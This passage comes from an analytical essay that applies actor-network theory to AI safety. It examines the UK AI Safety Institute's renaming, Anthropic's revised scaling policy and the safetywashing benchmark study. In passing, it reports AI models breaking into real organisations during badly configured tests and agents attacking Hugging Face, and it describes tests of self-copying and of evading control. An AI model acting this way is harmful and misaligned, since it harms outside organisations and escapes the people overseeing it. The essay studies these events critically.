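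He also expects the community to turn some candidates away. As the blogger Nehrlich describes the process, an excluded group states its demands and negotiates for a place, and the others then admit it or push it back to the margins. Nehrlich was impressed that the community has to make this choice explicitly. At St Brieuc, a skipper who had lost his place in the bay would at least know that others had decided against him, and he could come back with a better case.

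*Politics of Nature* gets closer to the problem of the baseline than Latour's other proposals of the time, because it makes people rank what they care about. But Latour leaves the ranking to them. If the fishermen had discussed the matter fully, put that winter's catch first, and then dredged the bay until it was empty, they would have carried out all four tasks. Latour could reply that the empty bay would soon leave them perplexed again. That is fair if the scallops can recover, but dredging had helped to nearly wipe out the stock at Brest.

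A community also needs members who are willing to negotiate. Stengers writes in *Challenge of Ontological Politics* that diplomacy can work only between parties that accept peace as a possibility. She thinks one powerful party, "the global West", is not equipped to accept it. An ally has little reason to attend a parliament if it can get what it wants without one.

In *An Inquiry into Modes of Existence* (published in English in 2013), Latour gave up looking for a single standard. He held that science, law, politics and a dozen other activities each have their own conditions of success and failure. Scientists succeed when they bring back reliable information about something out of reach, and politicians when they draw a group together and keep it together, so it is a mistake to judge a speech as if it were a laboratory report. On these terms, the researchers' count of larvae was a success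 for the season they made it in, while the delegates failed because the group they spoke for didn't stay together. Latour includes morality among the activities, and says that people fail at it when they stop asking whether their means suit their ends. The researchers would have benefited from that reminder after the raid, but it wouldn't have told them which end to prefer.

### Which scallop?

Annemarie Mol, a Dutch philosopher trained in medicine, spent four years visiting a Dutch university hospital, where she watched doctors deal with atherosclerosis, or hardening of the arteries, in patients' legs. A pathologist finds a plaque in an artery that a surgeon has removed. In the consulting room, the disease is pain when the patient walks. Other staff measure a loss of blood pressure or look for a narrowing on an X-ray. In *The Body Multiple*, Mol (2002) argues that each of these practices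 "enacts" a slightly different disease, and that much of a hospital's work goes into fitting the versions together.

If she is right, a doctor can't choose a treatment just by asking which description is true, because several may be true at once. Someone has to decide whether to treat the pain or the narrowing. Mol (1999) had already named the politics of such choices in *Ontological politics*. Deciding what to treat resembles choosing a baseline, since a treatment that widens an artery may still leave the patient in pain.

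Mol's distinction between a "politics of who" and a "politics of what" bears directly on process and result. Medical ethicists had mostly asked the first kind of question, who should decide about a treatment, and had tried to move decisions from doctors to patients. Mol wants to add the second, what it would be good to do. A patient who has won the right to choose may still not know whether to have the operation.

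Mol has two further objections to asking only who decides. The question draws attention to the moment of decision and away from what led up to it. A patient may be free to choose, but only between surgery and no treatment, because nobody offered a programme of walking exercises. The question also leaves the facts to professionals, on the assumption that they can present them neutrally and let others choose. Doctors at the hospital told her that however neutral they tried to be, the way they presented the facts strongly affected what patients made of them.

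Her objection about single moments is useful in the St Brieuc case. The delegates agreed to the programme in 1974, but at the conference two years earlier the participants had mostly discussed the researchers' report on Japan. If nobody had compared collectors with, say, stricter limits on dredging, the delegates chose from a short list that others had drawn up.

We can also ask which scallop the programme was for. To a fisherman, a scallop was an adult he could dredge and sell that winter. To the biologists it was a larva that might attach itself to a net, and to a buyer it was a meal, preferably with its coral. The programme favoured larvae, and adults that nobody would sell for two or three years. The question makes it easier to see what the researchers were asking fishermen to give up.

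But Mol doesn't judge whether it was worth giving up. She explains more clearly than the other theorists why a fair procedure isn't enough, but declines to say what would be. In her preface, she says that somebody needs to ask how appropriate the different versions of a disease are, but that she won't do so in this book. She wanted to supply a vocabulary for the discussion.

### Tests for a public forum

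Callon, who took no side on the scallops in 1986, later helped to write a list of tests that people can apply to a real meeting. *Acting in an Uncertain World* (Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe, 2009) deals with public disputes over technical matters such as nuclear waste, genetically modified organisms and mobile phone masts. The book argues that elected politicians and specialists can't handle such disputes by themselves. It recommends "hybrid forums", in which experts, politicians and ordinary citizens meet.

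*Hybrid forums* (2019), a presentation prepared for a European food project, lists the book's three main criteria as the intensity, openness and quality of the dialogue. A forum is more intense if ordinary people join the investigation early, while the experts are still working out what to ask. It is more open if the participating groups are varied and their spokespersons really represent them. The quality of the dialogue depends on whether participants can argue their case seriously and over time. Further criteria cover how the organisers run the forum: equal access, debates that outsiders can follow and trace, and clear rules.

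Callon described the St Brieuc programme without criticism, but it does badly on most of these tests, which he later helped to write. Although representatives of the fishermen attended the first conference, the researchers arrived with their question largely formed. The delegates didn't really represent the fishermen, and there was no discussion with them whose quality we could assess. The programme does better on traceability, since Callon could reconstruct much of what happened.

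These are all tests of process, and an organiser can pass many of them for show. In *La démocratie technique en débat*, his review of the French edition, Aggeri observed that public participation looked more like an alibi than a solution anyone was seriously considering. He was describing the wider debate in France rather than the book, and the book's authors could answer that their tests would expose a sham. A traceable forum leaves a record of what people asked for, which anyone can compare with what the authorities did next.

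A good forum may also be the wrong tool. Pestre, in *The politics of hybrid forums*, acknowledges an immense debt to Callon but calls for "a more complex political philosophy" that allows for many kinds of regulation. The later history of St Brieuc fits this view, to the extent that fishing limits and more selective gear brought the scallops back. Fishermen may accept such limits more readily after a good discussion, but someone still has to enforce them against outvoted skippers.

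### A fair process and a worse agenda

A critic can accept all these standards as an account of fairness and still object that a fair process may lead to a worse agenda. If every boat owner in the bay had come to Brest in 1974, heard the evidence, argued for a week and voted to dredge the reserve at once, Callon and his co-authors could hardly have faulted the meeting, but fewer scallops would have been left to breed. An unfair process can also do some good, as the raid on the reserve may have done.

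Defenders reply that nobody can judge a result outside some process. To say that the scallops are recovering, somebody has to choose a measure, collect figures and persuade others to accept them. Latour suggested in *On recalling ANT* that the theory's political use lay in finding procedures that would let people negotiate. He didn't think a sociologist could judge the outcome from outside those negotiations.

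One of Mol's examples, taken from the sociologist Steven Epstein's history of early AIDS drug trials in the United States, gives this reply some force. Researchers at first enrolled mainly white men infected through gay sex. They also told participants to take no drugs except the one on trial, although many needed others for AIDS-related infections. ACT UP, an organisation of patients and their supporters, protested against both practices and later won seats on the committees that designed the trials. The researchers then admitted women and drug addicts, and found that they could allow other medicines if they adapted their statistical methods.

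Even the measure of success was open to dispute. The researchers began by counting deaths. When patients started to live somewhat longer, people argued that counting deaths was too slow, so the researchers counted T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Later they gave up that measure too. Before anyone could judge the drugs by their results, they had to settle, through some process, what would count as a good result.

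But the rest of the story favours the critics. In 1994 the Concorde trial in Britain, Ireland and France reported that giving AZT early raised patients' T-cell counts without helping them live longer. As the defenders would expect, it took another process, a large trial, to discover this. But the trial could reveal the problem only because how long patients lived didn't depend on what any committee agreed. People could have adopted the T-cell count after a fair discussion and still have been wrong to rely on it.

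So the defenders are right that we need procedures to learn about results, which is a reason to care about fair procedures even when we care most about the outcome. The people a plan affects often know why it will fail. If the researchers at St Brieuc had talked to more of the fishermen, they might have learned that a reserve full of adult scallops would not survive the winter. But they couldn't have learned from a better meeting why the collectors would be empty, since nobody in the bay knew.

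## What does the theory show, and miss, in two real changes to the AI safety agenda?

No published study seems to have applied Callon's stages and rules to AI safety as a field. Researchers have instead described the field's culture, mapped who writes papers with whom, and traced the money and power around it. Most also judge whether things are going well, so they must draw on some standard.

### Where existing studies get their verdicts

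Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an early study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge, an idea that Knorr-Cetina developed partly from her work on high-energy physics. They studied the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, works for a company that builds language models, and spends her spare time reading safety papers on the community's forums. Some of the study is now dated because it describes the excitement of 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was paying for much of the field's growth. His foundation closed after his exchange went bankrupt.

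A summary by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, says that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating the community's claims. It does help, because if ten forecasters who expect dangerous AI soon all read the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts would be. But they could still be right, and we would have to examine their arguments to find out.

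In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which studies bias, unfairness and other harms that AI systems already cause. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. They then drew a network of the people who had written at least two of these papers. In this network, 83.1 per cent of ties between co-authors joined people in the same field. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

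The gap is probably real, but it may be less sharp than the headline figure. By the paper's count, 51 per cent of the 4,564 people in the network had a mixed record, so the size of the gap depends a lot on how one classifies them. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected one per cent of authors sit on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of that concentration therefore seems to come from a few people having very many co-authors, which would be true whatever they worked on.

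Roytburg and Miller want the fields to unite because, they argue, a safe system must also be just and a just system must be controllable. The network data can't establish this claim about AI systems. Heart surgeons and dentists also rarely write papers together, and few people think this harms patients. To show that the separation is harmful, we would need cases in which a safety team missed something that an ethics researcher would have caught, or the reverse.

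*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to actor-network theory. It cites Latour and Law and uses terms such as enrolment and obligatory passage points, but combines these with the sociologist Manuel Castells's work on networks of power and with research on how markets form. It argues that AI companies and their investors are building a network of wealth and power, and that five "decoys", including safety, keep critics from noticing. In this account, companies talk about the risk of human extinction in a way that makes them look like the best people to prevent it, and the resulting debate about technical safeguards does not challenge their power.

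Vertesi and her colleagues openly judge the industry by accountability and justice, a standard they brought to their study of the network. Someone who admired the companies could trace the same investments and data centres and describe a country building useful infrastructure. By using the word "decoy", Vertesi and her colleagues also assume that losing control of AI is either unlikely or less important than the concentration of power. They answer that we will have to live with the companies' power whether or not the predicted machines arrive. That is a good reason to study power, but we would still have to decide how much attention the machines deserve.

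Vertesi and her colleagues' idea of a decoy also covers nearly every response. On their account, people who consult affected communities, write regulations or expose biased algorithms all end up helping the industry. Like Law's idea of betrayal, the label is too broad to show which responses were mistakes. Vertesi and her colleagues do favour some responses, such as stronger antitrust enforcement, but they rely on a separate standard to choose them, which is whether they think a response would reduce the companies' power.

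### An institute changes its name

In November 2023 the British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a state body that would test advanced AI models. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely.

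The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its early tests would probably cover four areas: how far models could help people do harm, such as by cyber-attack; their effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination; how well their safeguards worked; and whether they had abilities that might lead to a loss of control. The paper said that both safety and security were in scope, but that the institute would not be a regulator or be responsible for decisions to release a model.

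On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on using AI in public services. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

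Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched public expectations and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He wrote that other parts of his department would deal with bias, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals who misused them.

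Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute from the beginning, supported Kyle's account and said the institute had always focused on security. The 2023 paper doesn't quite fit this, since it listed bias among the early priorities. But the paper was a plan, which is weak evidence of what the institute went on to do, and Hogarth was better placed than most to know.

Critics objected for different reasons. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worried that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more concerned about the work that remained. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the institute might investigate military uses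 of AI, but warned that superficial checks could clear systems that weren't ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. By contrast, Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, complained that the government was still too interested in risk, and would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to help people adopt the technology.

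### Who joined and what moved

An actor-network account of the renaming would start with the fact that the institute had no power, from the beginning, to make companies hand over their models. Under the 2023 paper, exchanges of information were voluntary, so the institute had to give companies a reason to cooperate.

The institute could offer secret knowledge. The same paper argued that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because such tests need very sensitive information. A company can't easily ask a university to test whether its model would help somebody build a chemical weapon, but it has many more places to go for a test of bias. In Callon's terms, security expertise was a good means of interessement, because it separated the institute from anyone else who might offer to test the same models. This is an inference from the documents, which don't record companies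 reasoning this way. If this is right, the institute had a reason to drift towards security before any minister wanted to rename it.

The enrolled parties also changed. The Home Office gained a joint team, and the press release prominently featured defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. The 2023 paper had said that the tests of social effects would build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, among other organisations. Fifteen months later, one of the institute's staff was criticising the new remit in the newspapers. Somebody who read only the criticism would take him for an outsider, although the original plan had given his organisation a part.

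The loose meaning of "safety" may have helped hold the earlier alliance together. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", Star and James Griesemer's term for something that lets communities cooperate without agreeing on a definition. People worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction could both see a place for their concerns in an institute for AI safety. "Security" is a narrower word, and it suits police officers and defence scientists better than researchers who study discrimination in automated decisions.

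Freedom of speech is an odder case. It isn't among the four areas for testing in the 2023 paper, so the government was renouncing something the institute had apparently never planned to test. Earlier that week, at the Paris summit on AI, Britain and the United States had both declined to put their names to the joint declaration. Ministers may have meant the phrase for an American audience, but Kyle doesn't say so in any of his documents, and an analyst who follows the links would need a letter or a witness to establish this one.

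Concern about losing control of AI survived the change, but it was expressed in new language. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The "autonomous systems" area covers both misuse that escalates out of control and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. A worry once held mainly by philosophers is now listed with fraud and hacking as a threat to the country. The team responsible borrowed accident-tracing methods from nuclear power and aviation, and built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

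Tests also helped to advance the new priorities. The institute had more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills. To test for criminal misuse, staff and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large set, and ran them on several models. Another model then marked each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. Staff can run such a set on the next model with little extra effort, and officials can compare the resulting figures. Bias has no area of its own in the agenda, although some of it might fall under societal resilience. A team that has built tests for one problem but not another will probably keep finding more to report about the first.

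The institute's dependence on companies, the value of secret knowledge and the growing collection of tests all favoured the change Kyle made. A different minister might have kept the old name and still overseen much the same work. Explaining the change by motive leaves most of this out. Kyle may have abandoned vulnerable people to please defence officials and AI companies, or he may have sensibly dropped distractions to concentrate on serious threats, but both explanations treat the decision as his alone.

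### What the new name bought

By late 2026 the institute had become influential. According to the AI Security Institute, it already had £66 million a year in funding and over 100 technical staff. Its research included alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended) and control (how to oversee them if they don't). In October the government planned to invest another £120 million in it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds that the government set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate rogue AI agents.

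In early December the institute published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the model solved the institute's hardest hacking test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. The testers had expected the test to last for months. They had shared the findings with the prime minister before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control.

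This is the best evidence that the change was an improvement by the field's own standards. A security test seems to have helped a worry about losing control of AI reach the head of the government. But a hacking test shows what a model can do when someone asks it to attack, which is only part of what we would need to know to judge whether it might escape oversight. OpenAI had already released the model two weeks before the findings came out. The company said the institute had tested an earlier version and the public one had stricter safeguards.

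The old weakness also remained. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but point out that it still has no legal power to demand access and depends on the companies' goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it tests, but the documents don't show whether anybody acted on it.

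The description runs out at about this point. To call the renaming a corruption or an improvement, we would still need to know:

- how many people worked on bias and on loss of control before February 2025, and how many did afterwards;
- whether anyone else, including the schemes Kyle named, took over the tests of bias that the institute gave up, and on the same models;
- whether the institute's tests would detect a model that could really evade human control;
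- whether any company delayed or changed a model because of the institute's findings, and whether it would have done so under the old name;
- whether the institute ever softened or held back a finding to keep its access.

Even with all of these facts, people could disagree about what the institute was for. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple account on which the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that account, dropping bias removed part of AI safety. Someone who thinks the field exists to prevent catastrophes would say that bias had never quite belonged in it.

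### Anthropic's promise to pause

A year after signing the agreement with the British government, Anthropic changed its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each level matched a degree of danger in a model with the safeguards the company would need. If its models became more dangerous before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the training of more powerful ones until they were ready.

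From the start, in the 2023 policy, the promise allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. An October 2024 revision added a footnote about ordinary competitors. If another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then be adding little to the overall risk. It said it would then admit how dangerous the situation was and press the American government to act.

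*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's page on the policy, presents version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which publish the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

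Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, for example, it had applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed it, though it hadn't established that it did. Governments had also been slower to regulate than the company had hoped, and it thought no company could meet some of the stricter requirements alone. Above all, it argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

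Critics replied that a company most needs a promise to pause when stopping would be costly, and that this was when the new version released Anthropic from that promise. The AI policy publication Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation organisation, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. Vertesi and colleagues argue that AI companies use the language of safety to make their products stand out to investors, and they discuss Anthropic as an example. A reader of their work might go further than the critics and say that the pledge had already served that purpose.

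### A rival in the small print

Callon's vocabulary shows how many other actors the original pledge depended on. Anthropic's staff had to build safeguards in time. The tests had to produce clear results, since a threshold is little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Rivals were supposed to adopt similar policies, and governments were supposed to turn the best of these into law.

The enrolment partly succeeded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within a year, though it is easier to copy a framework than to become willing to stop. The tests worked less well than the plan required, and no American law made other companies pause. The rivals were a little like the fishermen at St Brieuc, who could spoil a programme they had never personally accepted.

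The documents also show competitors becoming more central to the policy. In 2023 only a reckless competitor in an extreme emergency could justify loosening the rules. By late 2024 a footnote let competition from an ordinary company justify it. In 2026 the main decision about whether to pause came to include who was ahead. The model's abilities and the company's safeguards had been the obligatory passage point for further training, and now the company also had to consider its position in a race.

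People who attribute the change to greed or hard-headed realism usually start in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pledge. They miss the two earlier exceptions, which suggest that the company had doubts about stopping alone almost from the beginning. They may also miss the role of the tests. If the tests had given a clear yes or no, Anthropic would have found it harder to keep training without admitting that it had broken its word.

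But an account like this can easily become a defence of the company, because it relies on documents the company wrote. In those documents, Anthropic acts as it does because slow governments and reckless competitors force it to. Anthropic is also a competitor, and each model it releases gives the others a reason to hurry. An analyst who listed "competition" as one more actor alongside the tests and the footnotes would hide that Anthropic helps produce it. To do better, she would have to write the same account again from inside a rival company, where Anthropic would be one of the competitors refusing to slow down.

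### The pauses of summer 2026

Six months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external tests of hacking skills. It had also paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

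In the summer of 2026 Anthropic paused particular environments and tests, and decided for itself when to restart them. In its 2023 policy, it had threatened to halt the training of more powerful models until it had adequate safeguards. Supporters could take the 2026 pauses as a sign that the old pledge was unnecessary, since the company stopped when it had a good reason, but the pledge covered a different kind of pause. Someone who counted only whether a "pause" had taken place would miss that difference.

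The trigger was different too. Under the old policy, tests were meant to warn the company that a model was becoming dangerous. This time the tests did the damage, because people had set them up so that the models could reach real organisations. Actor-network theory is good at noticing causes like this. A list of stakeholders would not include a faulty test configuration, but this one seems to have done more to interrupt Anthropic's work that summer than the Responsible Scaling Policy did.

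In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to recruit the rivals again. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide effort to coordinate pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. So by the autumn Anthropic was asking the industry to do together what it had stopped promising to do alone. The documents fit two readings. Anthropic may have been consistent, since it had always said that it wanted others to join in, or it may have been asking for a slowdown that its competitors were unlikely to grant.

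To judge the change of policy, we would mostly need information that none of these documents records. We would need to know whether the safeguards on the models Anthropic has trained since February 2026 were good enough, and which of those models it would have delayed under the old pledge. We would also need to know how much of its training the summer pause interrupted, what it fixed before resuming, and whether any outsider checked. The hardest thing to find out would be what the other companies would have done if Anthropic had stopped. Its main argument for dropping the pledge is that they would have carried on, so stopping would have made the world no safer. It may well be right, but no company has yet stopped for long enough to test this.

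## What standards can be added to reach a verdict?

If Anthropic published everything about its decision to drop the pause pledge, including which models the old policy would have delayed, we could describe the change much more precisely. We would still need a standard for deciding whether it was for the worse. The standards that Latour, Mol and Callon proposed mostly concern how people reach decisions. Scholars outside actor-network theory have more practice judging results in organisations, protest groups, scientific programmes and AI tests.

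### When the means become the end

An organisation can lose its purpose without anyone deciding to abandon it. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the American sociologist Merton (1957) describes how this happens in an office. The office needs reliable staff, so it trains them to follow its rules strictly. They come to value the rules for their own sake and forget what the rules are for, which Merton calls the "displacement of goals". They then can't adapt to cases nobody foresaw, and the discipline that usually makes the office efficient causes it to fail in those cases.

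His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials refused him citizenship papers because the expedition had taken him out of the country, although he had travelled on an American ship to an American base. The rule presumably existed to check that applicants had settled in the United States, but officials applied it to a man away on American business.

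Merton attributes such behaviour partly to officials' pride in their craft, and doesn't think self-interest is the main cause. A research team that has spent years building a test might, out of the same pride, keep running it after they have stopped learning anything new from it. That would be a loss but not corruption, because no ally had asked them to do it.

Merton's standard is weak because some rules work only if people keep them when it is inconvenient. Supporters of Anthropic's decision could compare the old pledge with the rule Balchen's officials applied, and critics could answer that the pledge was meant for exactly this situation, but we can't use Merton's standard to decide who is right.

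Allies can also displace a goal. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency set up in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. The authority feared local resistance, so it promised to work through local institutions. It ran much of its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organisation of better-off farmers. Selznick called this "co-optation", his term for bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to ward off a threat. He distinguished giving outsiders real power from giving them only a visible role.

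The colleges gained real power. Their support helped protect the authority and its electricity programme, but the authority's farm staff came to defend the colleges' interests and opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers. The authority also gave up its policy of buying a wide strip of land around its reservoirs for public use. Applying Selznick's standard means asking who gained a share in decisions, what the organisation got in return, and which policies then changed.

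His standard identifies what was given up to win allies, but not whether the exchange was worthwhile. If the concessions on farming saved the dams, someone who wanted cheap electricity for the valley could call the bargain an improvement, while a tenant farmer could call it a corruption. The history is also open to dispute. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the authority's early years, emphasises conflicts within the New Deal, President Roosevelt's reform programme, and what it calls "ruthless domination". A change that looks like a concession to allies may therefore be the result of one faction defeating another.

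### Winning a seat and winning the argument

Another American sociologist, William Gamson, separated being accepted by the powerful from getting something out of them. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied a sample of 53 American groups that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative, for instance by negotiating with it, and whether the people it spoke for gained what it had sought. The answers give four outcomes:

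| | Won gains | Won no gains |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Not accepted | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Acceptance and gains usually came together. Of the 53 groups, 42 won both or neither, and the other eleven won only one. A field whose leaders meet ministers and sit on advisory boards may have won a full response, or it may have been co-opted. To find out which, we have to look at what changed outside the meetings.

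Gamson also found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that groups trying to replace their opponents rarely won. He thought a group's organisation and tactics mattered too. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same cases in 1980 and argued that the timing of success depended on national crises instead.

That dispute exposes a weakness in using the four outcomes to grade a strategy, because a group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to anything it did. Gamson also measured gains against each group's own demands, so a group that first cut its demands to what its opponents would accept could score a full response.

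### Is the programme still getting anywhere?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a change in what researchers believe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he thought Karl Popper's standard made scientists give up a theory too quickly when a prediction failed. He thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for decades although Mercury's orbit didn't fit it. He also thought they were right to accept that the Earth goes round the Sun long before 1838, when astronomers using telescopes first detected the slight shift in the nearest stars that this motion should cause.

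He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Researchers in a programme protect a "hard core" of central claims and adjust a "protective belt" of further assumptions when a prediction fails. For example, an astronomer can't predict a planet's position from Newton's laws without assumptions about the masses and positions of other bodies, so the astronomer can revise those assumptions and keep the laws.

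A programme is progressive if its revisions predict something new and unexpected, and at least some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if its revisions only explain away failures. Astronomers made the same kind of revision twice in the nineteenth century, with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they again supposed that an unknown planet was responsible, but nobody found one.

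The hard core of AI safety might be the claim that a sufficiently capable system could pursue aims its makers didn't intend and resist correction. The protective belt would include assumptions about what kind of system this will be. Daniel Filan, a researcher interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean 2024), recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Attention then moved to language models. Lakatos wouldn't object to that revision, but he would ask what the revised programme predicted. A written forecast, made before 2026, that agents given impossible tasks in a hacking test would break out of the test and attack a real company would count for much more than the prediction that AI systems will sometimes misbehave, which fits almost any incident.

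Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, and he set no deadline for judging a programme. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, no one can use the standard to decide when to abandon a programme. Like Stengers and Despret's test, the standard also doesn't measure how much a question matters. Nor does it suit a field that aims to prevent harm very well. If researchers foresee an accident and prevent it, they have done their job, but they can't point to the accident as evidence that their prediction was right.

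### Does a safety score measure safety?

AI researchers often judge progress by benchmarks, standard tests that produce a score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from a model's general ability. The title is their term for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

They took 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and adjusted them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models. Model *i*'s capability score is (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ, where *B* is the table of adjusted scores and *PC₁* is the list of weights. This single score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models.

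Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relation, and minus 100 per cent means the reverse order. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on overseeing advanced AI) | 88.8% |
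| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
| TAP | It resists tricks for obtaining harmful answers | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

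Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks tracked ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem, which meant a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

Ren and colleagues also describe how the confusion arises. People assume that whatever a famous safety researcher does is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe ordinary work as safety to please funders. The last of these is the easiest kind of translation, because the applicant may change only the label.

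A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless. Richer countries tend to have cleaner drinking water, but a water test still measures water quality. Ren and colleagues allow for this, and argue that if a safety property improves as models become more able, safety researchers should probably work on something else. This is sensible as long as the trend continues. But they go too far when they conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from the dangers of future systems to research problems for today, is a "counterproductive paradigm". Test scores from 2024 models can't settle what much more advanced systems would do.

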